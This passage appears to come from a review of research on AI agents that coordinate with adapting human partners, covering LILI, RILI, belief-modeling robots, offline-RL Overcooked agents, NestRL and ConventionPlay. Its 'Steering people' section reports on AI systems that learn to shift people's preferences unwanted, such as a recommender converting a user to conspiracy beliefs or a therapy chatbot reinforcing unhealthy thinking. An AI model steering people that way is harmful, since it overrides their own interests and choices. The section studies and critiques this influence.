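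The researchers also had two robot arms play air hockey. The striker always aimed away from where the blocker had last made a block. A blocker that moved at random stopped 18% of shots, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning stopped 44%, and one trained with LILI stopped 91%. Blocks on the left earned a bonus. The striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row, so it could shoot left at most half the time. It shot left 41% of the time against LILI, compared with about a third against a version of LILI that wasn't trained to influence it.

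A human expert then took 40 shots, also aiming away from the last block. The version without influence stopped 29 of them, and ordinary reinforcement learning stopped 18. The researchers also planned to test the full version with people, but it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which often failed when a person's shots were imprecise. So their results show that an agent can anticipate a person who follows a known rule, but not that it can influence that person.

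### When the rule itself changes

LILI learns a single rule for how partners change. But after a collision at the door, one person may start waiting while another becomes more stubborn, and the one who waits may lose patience a month later. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) presents RILI (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent), a method that allows for both differences.

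RILI first computes a code z for the partner's strategy in each of the last four encounters. From this sequence, another network infers a second code, p, for the rule the partner seems to be following. A third network then predicts

next z = φ(p, current z, what happened in the last encounter)

The same action by the robot can therefore lead to different predictions for a competitive person and a helpful one. The policy also receives a measure of how uncertain the predictions are, so the robot can choose a safe action when it can't tell what its partner will do.

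Parekh and Losey tested RILI in the circle game with a partner that switched at random among four rules, two of which didn't depend on what the agent did. When the partner's rule changed after 1% or 5% of encounters, RILI performed nearly as well as an agent that could see the target. Its performance fell as the rate of change rose to 20%, but it beat LILI and the other learning methods at every rate.

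A simple calculation suggests why. A history of four strategies contains three changes, and RILI has to predict a fourth. If the partner gets a new rule after 1% of encounters, the same rule covers all four changes 97% of the time. That share falls to 86% at a rate of 5%, 73% at 10% and 51% at 20%. A shorter history would go out of date less often but would contain less evidence about the rule.

In the first of two studies with people, 22 participants played a virtual game of tag in which they hid somewhere on a circle. RILI started with no experience and kept learning from one player to the next, over 15,000 rounds in total. It caught people 37% more often than LILI did. RILI started each round in the upper half of the circle, so it could catch people more easily if they hid there. In the last 1,000 rounds, people hid there significantly more often with RILI than with LILI. But each person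 played roughly 700 rounds with each agent, so those 1,000 rounds came from only about two people and are weak evidence that RILI can influence people in general.

In the second study, 11 people each chose one of five colored blocks per round, and a robot arm tried to pick the same one. The robot had practiced for 10,000 rounds with simulated people who copied its last choice, avoided it or ignored it. Over 30 rounds, RILI matched the person's choice more often than LILI did for 10 of the 11 people. LILI chose the middle block 87% of the time, which is a safe choice when the reward depends on the distance to the person's block.

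However, the researchers had asked participants to choose a pattern and keep to it. The study therefore shows that RILI can quickly recognize which pattern someone is following, but not how well it works when people change their pattern. The one person who did better with LILI than with RILI had used a pattern with RILI that it had not been trained on.

### Modeling what a person believes about a robot

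Designers can't interpret the codes in LILI and RILI, so a robot can't use them to work out what a person has misunderstood. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) instead models a person's beliefs about a robot and how those beliefs change with experience. In its main example, a person uses hand gestures to steer a robot arm that drifts to one side. At first she doesn't know about the drift, so she steers badly.

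Let θₜ be her beliefs at time t about how the arm moves. The learning rule is

θₜ₊₁ = f(θ₀, everything she has done and seen so far)

where f is a neural network. Nobody can observe θ, so Tian and colleagues infer it from her actions. They assume that she usually does what would work best if her beliefs were true, with the probability of an action u in situation x proportional to exp(Q(x, u; θₜ)). Q is the value she would expect from the action, given her beliefs. Training adjusts f and her initial beliefs θ₀ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers approximate the arm's motion with linear equations and her goals with a quadratic reward.

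The robot then plans with her beliefs as part of the state. When its task is to teach her, it loses reward for errors in her beliefs and for departing from her commands. Each movement is an equal mix of her command and the robot's.

Suppose the arm drifts 2 cm with each movement, and she corrects her estimate by a quarter of the difference between what she expected and what she saw. Starting from 0, she will estimate the drift at about 1.2 cm after three movements. If the robot exaggerates the first drift to 6 cm and then behaves normally, her estimate after three movements will be about 1.7 cm. But if she corrects by three quarters of the difference, the exaggerated movement will leave her with an estimate of 4.5 cm, which is further from the truth than her initial estimate. The robot therefore needs a model of how she learns before it can set how much to exaggerate.

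Tian and colleagues also tested directly how much a fixed human model hurts performance, though with simulated people. They compared their robot with one that assumes people never learn. In one task, the person wants to put an object on a full tray, and only the robot knows that another tray is empty. The robot that modeled learning pushed toward the empty tray early on, until the person changed her mind, and then needed to help less. The other robot pushed too weakly to change her mind, kept losing reward through disagreement, and eventually followed her commands.

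For their study with people, the researchers fitted the learning rule to recordings of 12 people steering the arm without help. Ten others then used the arm with and without teaching, with the drift in a different direction each time. The teaching robot exaggerated the drift at first. Participants' commands were significantly closer to ideal with teaching than without it (p = .001), but participants didn't feel that they had performed better or understood the robot better. Each attempt lasted about a minute, and the study had no final test without the robot's help, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement would last.

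The recordings also contained no exaggerated drift, so the robot had to extrapolate how people would learn from it. This is another case of induced shift, here in a model of learning. The extrapolation seems to have been good enough in this case, but a longer or stranger lesson would depend on it more.

### Influence learned from recorded games

An agent can also learn to influence people without predicting their beliefs or strategies. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Hong, Levine and Dragan trained agents entirely on recordings of people playing Overcooked together. Offline reinforcement learning estimates the value of each action from such recordings, without a simulator or further games. Their version lowers its estimates for actions that are rare in the data, which makes the agent less likely to choose an action just because its value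 was overestimated.

The agent can combine what it learns from recordings of different games. In one recording, a player puts a plate down on the counter by mistake. In another, a player notices a plate nearby, stops what she was doing and serves the soup. The agent can learn from the first how to get a plate near its partner, and from the second that a plate there is valuable. It can conclude that it should put plates next to its partner, although nobody in the data did this on purpose.

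Hong and colleagues tested the agent with ten people in tasks that were not in the recordings. In one task, soups were worth double if the person delivered them. The agent placed a plate beside its human partner, who put down her onion to serve the soup. The agent earned more than agents trained by behavior cloning or by fictitious co-play (practice with a pool of self-play partners).

In a second experiment, soups made only of tomatoes were worth double. The agent also inferred a code for its partner's current strategy from recent play. It blocked the way to the onions until the person seemed to be heading for the tomatoes, then went back to cooking. With a scripted partner that always took onions, it did no better than the other agents, which suggests that it earned more with people because the people changed what they did. Rewards also rose between the first and last 100 steps, but some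 rise would be expected anyway because the pots start empty.

### Partners who switch during a task

More recent work has focused on detecting quickly when a partner changes. The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* gives each partner type a weight and multiplies it at every step by how well that type predicted the partner's action. With this rule alone, a type that had predicted badly for 1,000 steps would have almost no weight left and would need about as many good predictions to recover. The agent therefore redistributes a small share of the total weight equally among the types after each step, so that none falls too low to recover quickly.

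When the researchers replaced the agent's partner halfway through a game, a version without this sharing kept acting as if it were still playing with the old partner and earned less. In a study with 119 people, the full agent scored significantly higher than two agents trained with similar partners, although it was trained without human data.

In *Beyond Single Stationary Policies*, Wang, Tian and colleagues prepare a separate agent for each of a few recognizable jobs, such as filling pots or delivering soup. During the game, their program infers the person's job from her recent actions and switches to the matching agent. It usually beat three other agents when simulated partners changed jobs between or during games, and won most comparisons in a study with 25 volunteers. The program also has an "other" category. With only three jobs defined, leaving this category out reduced the average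 score with unskilled partners from 669 to 40.

Both programs respond to a change after it has begun. They don't predict how their own behavior will change a person, so, like other agents trained with fixed partners, they have no incentive to lead her to a better convention.

### What the data have to contain

Learning how people change takes more data than learning how they act. A single game of Overcooked gives a clone about 1,200 decisions to learn from. But if a person changes her strategy only between games, each pair of consecutive games shows just one change. The data also has to include varied AI behavior, because recordings of people playing with one AI policy don't show how they would respond to another, as in the narrow door example.

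Recordings of two people normally don't show how either would respond to an AI, but only some methods need recordings of people with machines.

| Method | Data behind the predictions | Test with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LILI, air hockey | Rounds against a robot | One expert, who played the version without influence |
| RILI, tag | 15,000 rounds with people | The same 22 people |
| RILI, blocks | 10,000 rounds with simulated people, then play with each participant | 11 people |
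| Tian and colleagues | 12 people steering an arm without help | 10 other people |
| Hong and colleagues | Games between people | 10 people |

Hong and colleagues' result shows that data from games between people can be enough when people respond in much the same way to a person or a program. For example, a plate on the counter is just as useful if a program put it there. To get varied reactions, the researchers also gave some players goals or information that their partners lacked. But such data would be a poor guide where people treat machines differently from other people, as they did in the market game.

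Data from many different people matter as well. Parekh and Losey adapted a general result from learning theory to limit how much worse RILI could do with new partners than with the N partners it has already met. On a cost scale from 0 to 1, the expected cost with new partners is at most the average so far plus

√[(K + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

Here δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and K measures how far training has moved the codes from their starting distribution. With δ at 5%, this margin is at least 0.26 for 40 partners and 0.06 for 1,000, even if K is zero. The guarantee applies only if the new partners come from the same population as the old ones.

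### Steering people

A system that can predict how its behavior will change people can also choose its behavior to change them, which they may not want. People playing tag with RILI were trying not to be caught, but RILI earned more reward if they hid where it could easily catch them. Hong and colleagues point out that an agent can use its influence to coach people when it knows something they don't, but can make them worse off when it pursues the wrong goal.

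One reply is that a system can influence people even if its model leaves out how they change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he will become a believer and want more of them. He would rate the first one −100 and, once he believes, each later one 100. A system that maximizes the sum of these ratings will convert him if it can show him at least three.

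Such a system doesn't need an explicit model of how Bob changes. Many recommender systems learn by trial and error to maximize clicks, and how users' tastes shift is part of the environment they learn from. If a shift in taste leads to more clicks, training can reward the recommendations that cause it.

Using only a person's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy a user who currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns when he would otherwise have begun to question them. An agent trained with a frozen clone can't learn to change the clone's rule, so it is less likely to plan to influence people in this way. But it can still change them by accident. For example, a robot that always goes first at the door teaches people to wait, whether or not its designers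 foresaw this.

This reply shows that a fixed model isn't a safeguard, but a model of change may still be unsafe. Predicting people's reactions makes it easier to influence them deliberately, whether that helps or harms them. Designers can limit how far ahead the system plans, as in the version of LILI without influence. That rules out schemes that need many encounters to work, but not clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and reduces users' trust only later.

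Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible goals for a system whose users' preferences can change, and found flaws in all of them. Some encouraged influence people might not want, and others were so restrictive that doing nothing was often the only acceptable policy. One of their own proposals allows influence only if it is unambiguously desirable, meaning that every set of preferences the person could come to have would rate the expected result at least as good as if the system had done nothing.

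Teaching someone that a robot arm drifts would probably pass this test, since she is likely to approve both before and after learning it. Steering a player toward an easy capture would fail, and so would converting Bob, who would object beforehand. Blocking someone's way to the onions is a less clear case, because she might welcome the higher score but resent being blocked. Applying the test requires a model of how people change, because designers have to know which preferences a person could develop.

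## Training an AI with simulated partners that adapt

Designers can also train simulated partners to respond to whoever they play with, and then train the AI with those partners. This gives the AI examples of adaptation without requiring designers to write a rule for it or collect data on how people change. Biswas and colleagues do this in NestRL. Their experiments also provide the clearest measurement so far of what happens when an agent trained with fixed partners plays with adaptive ones.

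### Three levels of partners

Their main test is a version of Overcooked in which two cooks have to settle on the same dish. The kitchen has the ingredients for three salads, and every salad needs one ingredient from each side of a divider that neither cook can cross. The pair has 40 steps to chop both ingredients, put them on a shared plate and deliver the salad. The cooks can't talk, so each salad is a possible convention. The same pair plays five games in a row, and most of the agents remember the earlier games.

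NestRL borrows an idea from research on strategic thinking, in which each player reasons about someone who reasons one level less deeply.

| Level | Practices with | Typical behavior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No one (hand-written program) | Always makes the same salad |
| 1 | The three level-0 programs | Waits to see which salad its partner is making, then helps |
| 2 | Ten level-1 agents | Starts on a salad first, so that its partner follows |

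With V again standing for the average reward, an agent at level 1 or 2 looks for the policy π that maximizes

(1/k) × [V(π, p₁) + V(π, p₂) + … + V(π, pₖ)]

where p₁ to pₖ are the frozen partners from the level below. Each stage is still a problem with one decision maker, because every partner follows an unchanging rule. But the level-1 rule includes a reaction to what the AI does, so an agent at level 2 can discover that leading pays.

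The level-1 agents learned to wait for their partner and the level-2 agent learned to lead, though no one programmed either behavior. Level-1 agents committed to a salad after their level-0 partner in 85.5% of games. The level-2 agent committed first in 79.6% of games with level-1 partners it had never played with. When it led, the partner's first ingredient belonged to the same salad 84% of the time.

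### Why the lower levels stay frozen

Training two agents together would also let each see the other adapt, but agents that learn together can invent private codes, like the Hanabi players whose color hints meant "play your newest card". A frozen partner can't help invent a code. If the agent starts turning in circles to signal lettuce, its partner won't learn what the circles mean, so the signal brings no reward and training won't reinforce it.

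For comparison, Biswas and colleagues trained nine pairs of agents jointly. These agents succeeded in 100% of games with their own partners but only 18.75% with new ones. Even agents from different runs that had settled on the same salad often failed together, so they must have differed in more than the recipe. The success rate of agents with nested training fell by only 4.9 to 27.7 percentage points with new partners, depending on the agents' design. The two drops aren't strictly comparable because the jointly trained agents played with agents from other runs, each with its own habits, while the nested agents played with partners that adapt.

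The paper also includes a theorem that nested training never produces a private code, which it defines as a way of coordinating that rests on arbitrary signals and fails with everyone who doesn't share it. The theorem assumes that

- the level-0 programs contain no private codes;
- each agent finds the best policy for a group of at least two partners, drawn with equal probability, and some single policy is a best response to all of them;
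- the partners stay frozen while the agent trains.

The proof starts with an agent that does as well as possible with every level-0 program. This agent is compatible with partners that have no private code. An agent that uses a private code is, by definition, compatible only with partners who share it, so the first agent can't be using one. The same argument then applies at each higher level.

The second assumption is demanding because it requires that an agent lose no reward while finding out which partner it has. Otherwise, it can't match an agent that knew from the start. This is plausible if a salad earns the same reward whenever it arrives within the 40 steps, but not if every step of delay lowers the reward. The theorem also doesn't prevent an agent from relying on the quirks of its frozen partners.

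This second problem was serious in Hanabi. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, started with a player that moves at random and trained five more levels one after another, each with the frozen level below it. The top agent averaged 22.77 points with its training partner but only 17.04 with the corresponding partners from other runs. When they trained all the levels at the same time, it averaged 23.47 with its training partner and 23.16 with those from other runs. The lower levels kept changing during training, so the agents above them encountered a wider range of play and couldn't rely on one partner's habits. Simultaneous training also raised the top agent's average with a clone of human players from 13.0 to 15.9.

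This may not contradict the case for freezing, because Cui and colleagues had only one partner at each level. NestRL's theorem requires at least two, and its level-2 agent had ten. Freezing prevents partners from inventing a code together, while having varied partners keeps the agent from depending on one partner's quirks. Training method and partner variety both matter, but neither experiment varied them separately.

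### When both players wait

An agent that practices only with fixed partners is a level-1 agent. It has learned that its partner will choose the salad. Such agents succeed about 95% of the time with fixed partners, but when the partner also adapts, each may wait for the other to choose until time runs out.

Biswas and colleagues tested six agent designs. The Generalist has only a memory of past play. LIAM is also trained to predict what its partner will see and do, but it forgets everything between games, while LIAMX is the same design with a memory that lasts through all five games. PACE is trained to identify which of its training partners it is playing with. LILI is the method described earlier for predicting a partner's next strategy, and the last design is NestRL's own. The researchers trained each design once with fixed partners and once with adaptive ones, then tested both versions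 with new adaptive partners.

| Design | Success after training with fixed partners | Success after nested training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIAMX | 35% | 92% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| NestRL's own design | 63% | 82% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |

Nested training improved every design, and three of the older ones then did at least as well as NestRL's own. So the gain comes from the choice of training partners, not one particular network. The rows are less comparable, because each design played with adaptive partners built on the same design. When the researchers treated the ten test partners as the sample, the gain was statistically significant for four of the six designs.

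The size of the drop from 95% depends partly on how the researchers chose the partners. They picked training and test groups whose level-1 agents did badly with each other, which probably lowered the figures in the middle column, since an agent trained with fixed partners is also a level-1 agent. An earlier report on the method, *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026), had quite different numbers. It tested eight adaptive partners and found a success rate of 90% for nested training and 57.5% for the next-best method, while LIAM failed in every game.

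Leading, or committing first, explains much of the difference between the two kinds of training. Apart from NestRL's own design, agents trained with fixed partners committed first in 23% to 46% of games, while the same designs did so in 73% to 94% after nested training. Games in which the level-2 agent led did not succeed significantly more often than games in which it followed (88.7% and 83.1%), but this comparison excludes games in which nothing reached the plate, as would happen if each cook waited for the other.

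A much simpler agent could probably beat all of these designs in this test, except perhaps the best. Level-1 agents have learned to follow the level-0 programs and succeed with them about 95% of the time. So a program that always makes tomato and carrot salad should do better with these agents than NestRL's own design, which succeeded 82% of the time. But the simple program would fail with any fixed partner that makes a different salad, so nested training is most useful when the AI doesn't know whether its partner can adapt.

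In a second game, two players on a grid have to pick up the same one of three fruits together. NestRL's agent was trained only with adaptive partners, but it followed fixed partners about as well as agents trained with them did, succeeding 94% of the time compared with their 93% to 95%. With adaptive partners, it succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 58% for the best of the other agents.

### Partners who can't follow every lead

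In a harder version of the kitchen with six salads, each partner can make only two of them. NestRL's agent succeeded in 77% of these games, while the other agents, which had trained with fixed partners, succeeded in 28% to 41%.

Biswas and colleagues describe the agent's strategy as probing. It picks up an ingredient and holds it while it watches its partner. A partner typically responds after 12 steps if it can use the ingredient and after 29 if it can't. But their figures imply that switching after a bad first choice led to success in less than 2% of all games. The agent's first ingredient suited its partner 87% of the time. When it didn't, the agent switched to a suitable one in 61% of games, and 21% of those games succeeded.

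Memory probably matters more. The partners come in three types with no ingredients in common, so an agent that guessed in the first of five games and remembered the answer would choose correctly in (1/3 + 4)/5 of all games, which is also 87%. On this reading, the agent uses most of the first game to find out its partner's type and benefits from knowing it in the next four.

The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1, which received a written description of each situation and had no training in the kitchen. It succeeded in every game with fixed partners and in 89% of games with adaptive partners who could make any salad, so a general-purpose model can take the lead without nested training. With partners who could make only two salads, it succeeded in 33% of games overall, but its success rate rose from 16% in the first game to 46% in the fifth as it learned what its partner could do.

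### Twenty-five people in the kitchen

For the user study, Biswas and colleagues recruited 25 people online. After some practice, each person played two five-game rounds with NestRL's agent and two with PACE, which had trained with fixed partners. The researchers varied the order of the agents between participants.

People and NestRL's agent delivered the salad in 79.6% of games, compared with 52.0% for people and PACE (p = .024). Over the five games of a round, the rate rose with NestRL's agent but stayed about the same with PACE, a significant difference in trend (p = .008). People also felt less rushed with NestRL's agent and rated it more adaptive, at 4.42 out of 7 compared with 2.56 for PACE.

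This is direct evidence that the method can help real people, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The reported test implies a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 51 percentage points. The two agents also differed in design, not just training. Nested training raised PACE's success rate to 83% in simulation, so PACE with nested training would have been the natural comparison.

The success rate may have risen because the agent, which remembers the earlier games in a round, learned which salad the person preferred. It may also have risen because people learned to follow the agent, or for both reasons. If people were mainly learning to follow, a program that always made the same salad might have done just as well. Each person spent only about seven minutes with each agent, so the study doesn't show what happens after weeks of use.

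### Learning when to lead

Leading matters more when some conventions are better than others. In the three-letter game, an agent that meets a person playing C should try to move the pair to A, but give up if she can't or won't follow. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) train agents to make this judgment.

They first train a group of agents by self-play from different random starting points, have every pair play together, and group the agents that do well with the same partners. Each group represents a convention. They then train adaptive partners, each with agents from at least two conventions but never all of them. The final agent practices with both the fixed agents and the adaptive partners. It has to find out what each partner can do, because always insisting on the best convention fails with some partners and always giving in wastes the flexibility of others.

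How long the agent should keep trying A depends on how common flexible partners are. Suppose a partner who starts with C might switch to A, but only after the agent has played A for three rounds. In a game of 20 rounds, those three rounds lose the pair 12 points if the partner never leaves C. If she switches, the pair earns 170 points instead of 80. Trying A is worthwhile if more than about 12% of partners who start with C are flexible. If a single round of A is enough, the threshold is 3.5%.

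Sriraman and colleagues tested their agent in three games. In the first, two players try to choose the same action out of eight in each of 20 rounds. In the second, they have to meet at one of six landmarks. In the third, Task-Relay, they build an object in one of five ways, passing it back and forth and applying tools. The table covers the versions in which every convention has a different value, and gives scores as a percentage of the highest possible reward. Many partners can't follow the best convention, so even a perfect agent would score below 100. Each pair lists the score of the best other method first and ConventionPlay's second.

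| Game | Fixed partners | Trained adaptive partners | Hand-written adaptive partners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching actions | 37.4 / 36.6 | 48.1 / 52.6 | 15.9 / 17.2 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 56.5 / 60.6 | 53.7 / 66.1 | 27.9 / 36.6 |
| Task-Relay | 44.3 / 44.7 | 14.5 / 53.7 | 24.8 / 58.6 |

The researchers report an overall gain of 10% to 50% with adaptive partners and a loss of 0% to 5% with fixed ones. The loss comes from probing. When a fixed partner always played the least valuable action, most other agents gave in within three rounds, while ConventionPlay's agent took three to six. The largest gains were in Task-Relay, where agents trained with fixed partners often waited for each other, as the level-1 cooks did.

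If all conventions are equally valuable, an agent has no reason to move its partner from one to another, and the paper reports that the methods then perform about equally well, though its detailed results vary more. In the matching game with equal values, ConventionPlay's agent scored 86 with trained adaptive partners, compared with 72 for the best other method, probably because leading also helps two flexible players agree at all. With fixed partners and equal values, it scored about 7 points less than the best other method both in Task-Relay and at the landmarks. Preparing an agent for partners that adapt can therefore lower its score by somewhat more than 5% when that preparation isn't needed.

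### How far the simulated partners resemble people

Both methods limit how deeply a partner reasons, as Loftin and Oliehoek suggested after proving that no learning rule can cooperate with every adaptive partner. Neither method is guaranteed to succeed, so the case for them depends on experiments, and most of the test partners in those experiments closely resemble the training partners. NestRL's test partners came from the same procedure as its training partners, with different random numbers, so an agent can do well with them by learning how networks trained on three hand-written programs tend to behave.

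ConventionPlay's hand-written partners are a stricter test, because their rules didn't come from training. In the matching game, for example, such a partner repeats one action until it sees the other player choose a second action that the partner also knows, then switches to that action. The agent's advantage held up well in Task-Relay and at the landmarks, but in the matching game it was so small that it could have been due to chance.

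These partners may also be more cooperative than people. A level-1 cook waits and follows without becoming less willing to do so. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes adapt irrationally or without reasoning about their partner, and they plan to base future level-1 partners on human behavior. In the hallway experiment, people who had seen a robot give in became harder to lead later. Neither method trains with partners like that. Sriraman and colleagues explain in an earlier version of their paper that they treat the partner's policy as fixed but able to follow several conventions. Such a partner can reveal a skill it already has, but it can't learn a new one or lose trust over several weeks.

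Some people also want to lead, and they could clash with an agent that has learned to go first. Results in the earlier version of ConventionPlay hint at this problem. In a matching game with conventions of different values, two copies of its agent earned 60% of the achievable reward together, while two copies of an agent based on Cui and colleagues' method earned 92%. The ConventionPlay agent had no such disadvantage in the landmark game, so the problem may depend on how easily each player can see where the other is heading.

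### A fair comparison with a cloned human

The user study shows that nested training can beat training with a few hand-written programs, but it didn't compare nested training with training against a clone of people. *CooT* (2025) includes a behavior-cloning agent in an Overcooked study with 36 people, but that agent imitates recorded play rather than playing a best response to a clone.

For a fair test, researchers would record pairs of people playing several games in a row in the kitchen with three salads. Those recordings would contain some adaptation, since people who can't talk have to adjust to each other to agree on a salad. The clone should therefore have a memory of the whole series, because otherwise nested training might perform better only because its simulated partners had memory and the clone didn't.

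The researchers would then train three copies of the same network for the same amount of time, one with the clone, one with level-1 partners and one with level-0 programs. A program that always makes the same salad would be a useful fourth competitor and easy to build. All the agents should act at human speed, as in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), which limited how often its agents could act to match average players.

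People differ greatly in skill, so each participant should play with every agent, in varying order. Simmons and colleagues plan to have each of their 100 participants also play alone, and to compare the agents relative to each person's own level. They point out that researchers rarely check whether agents rank the same with people as with simulated partners.

A study like this would have to be larger than NestRL's. A standard calculation suggests that about 36 people are enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one between NestRL's agent and PACE. If a clone-trained agent performed better than PACE and the effect were half as large, the study would need about 140 people.

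Participants would also have to play with each agent long enough to change their behavior, and the researchers would have to report early and late games separately, to distinguish errors in the clone from response shift.
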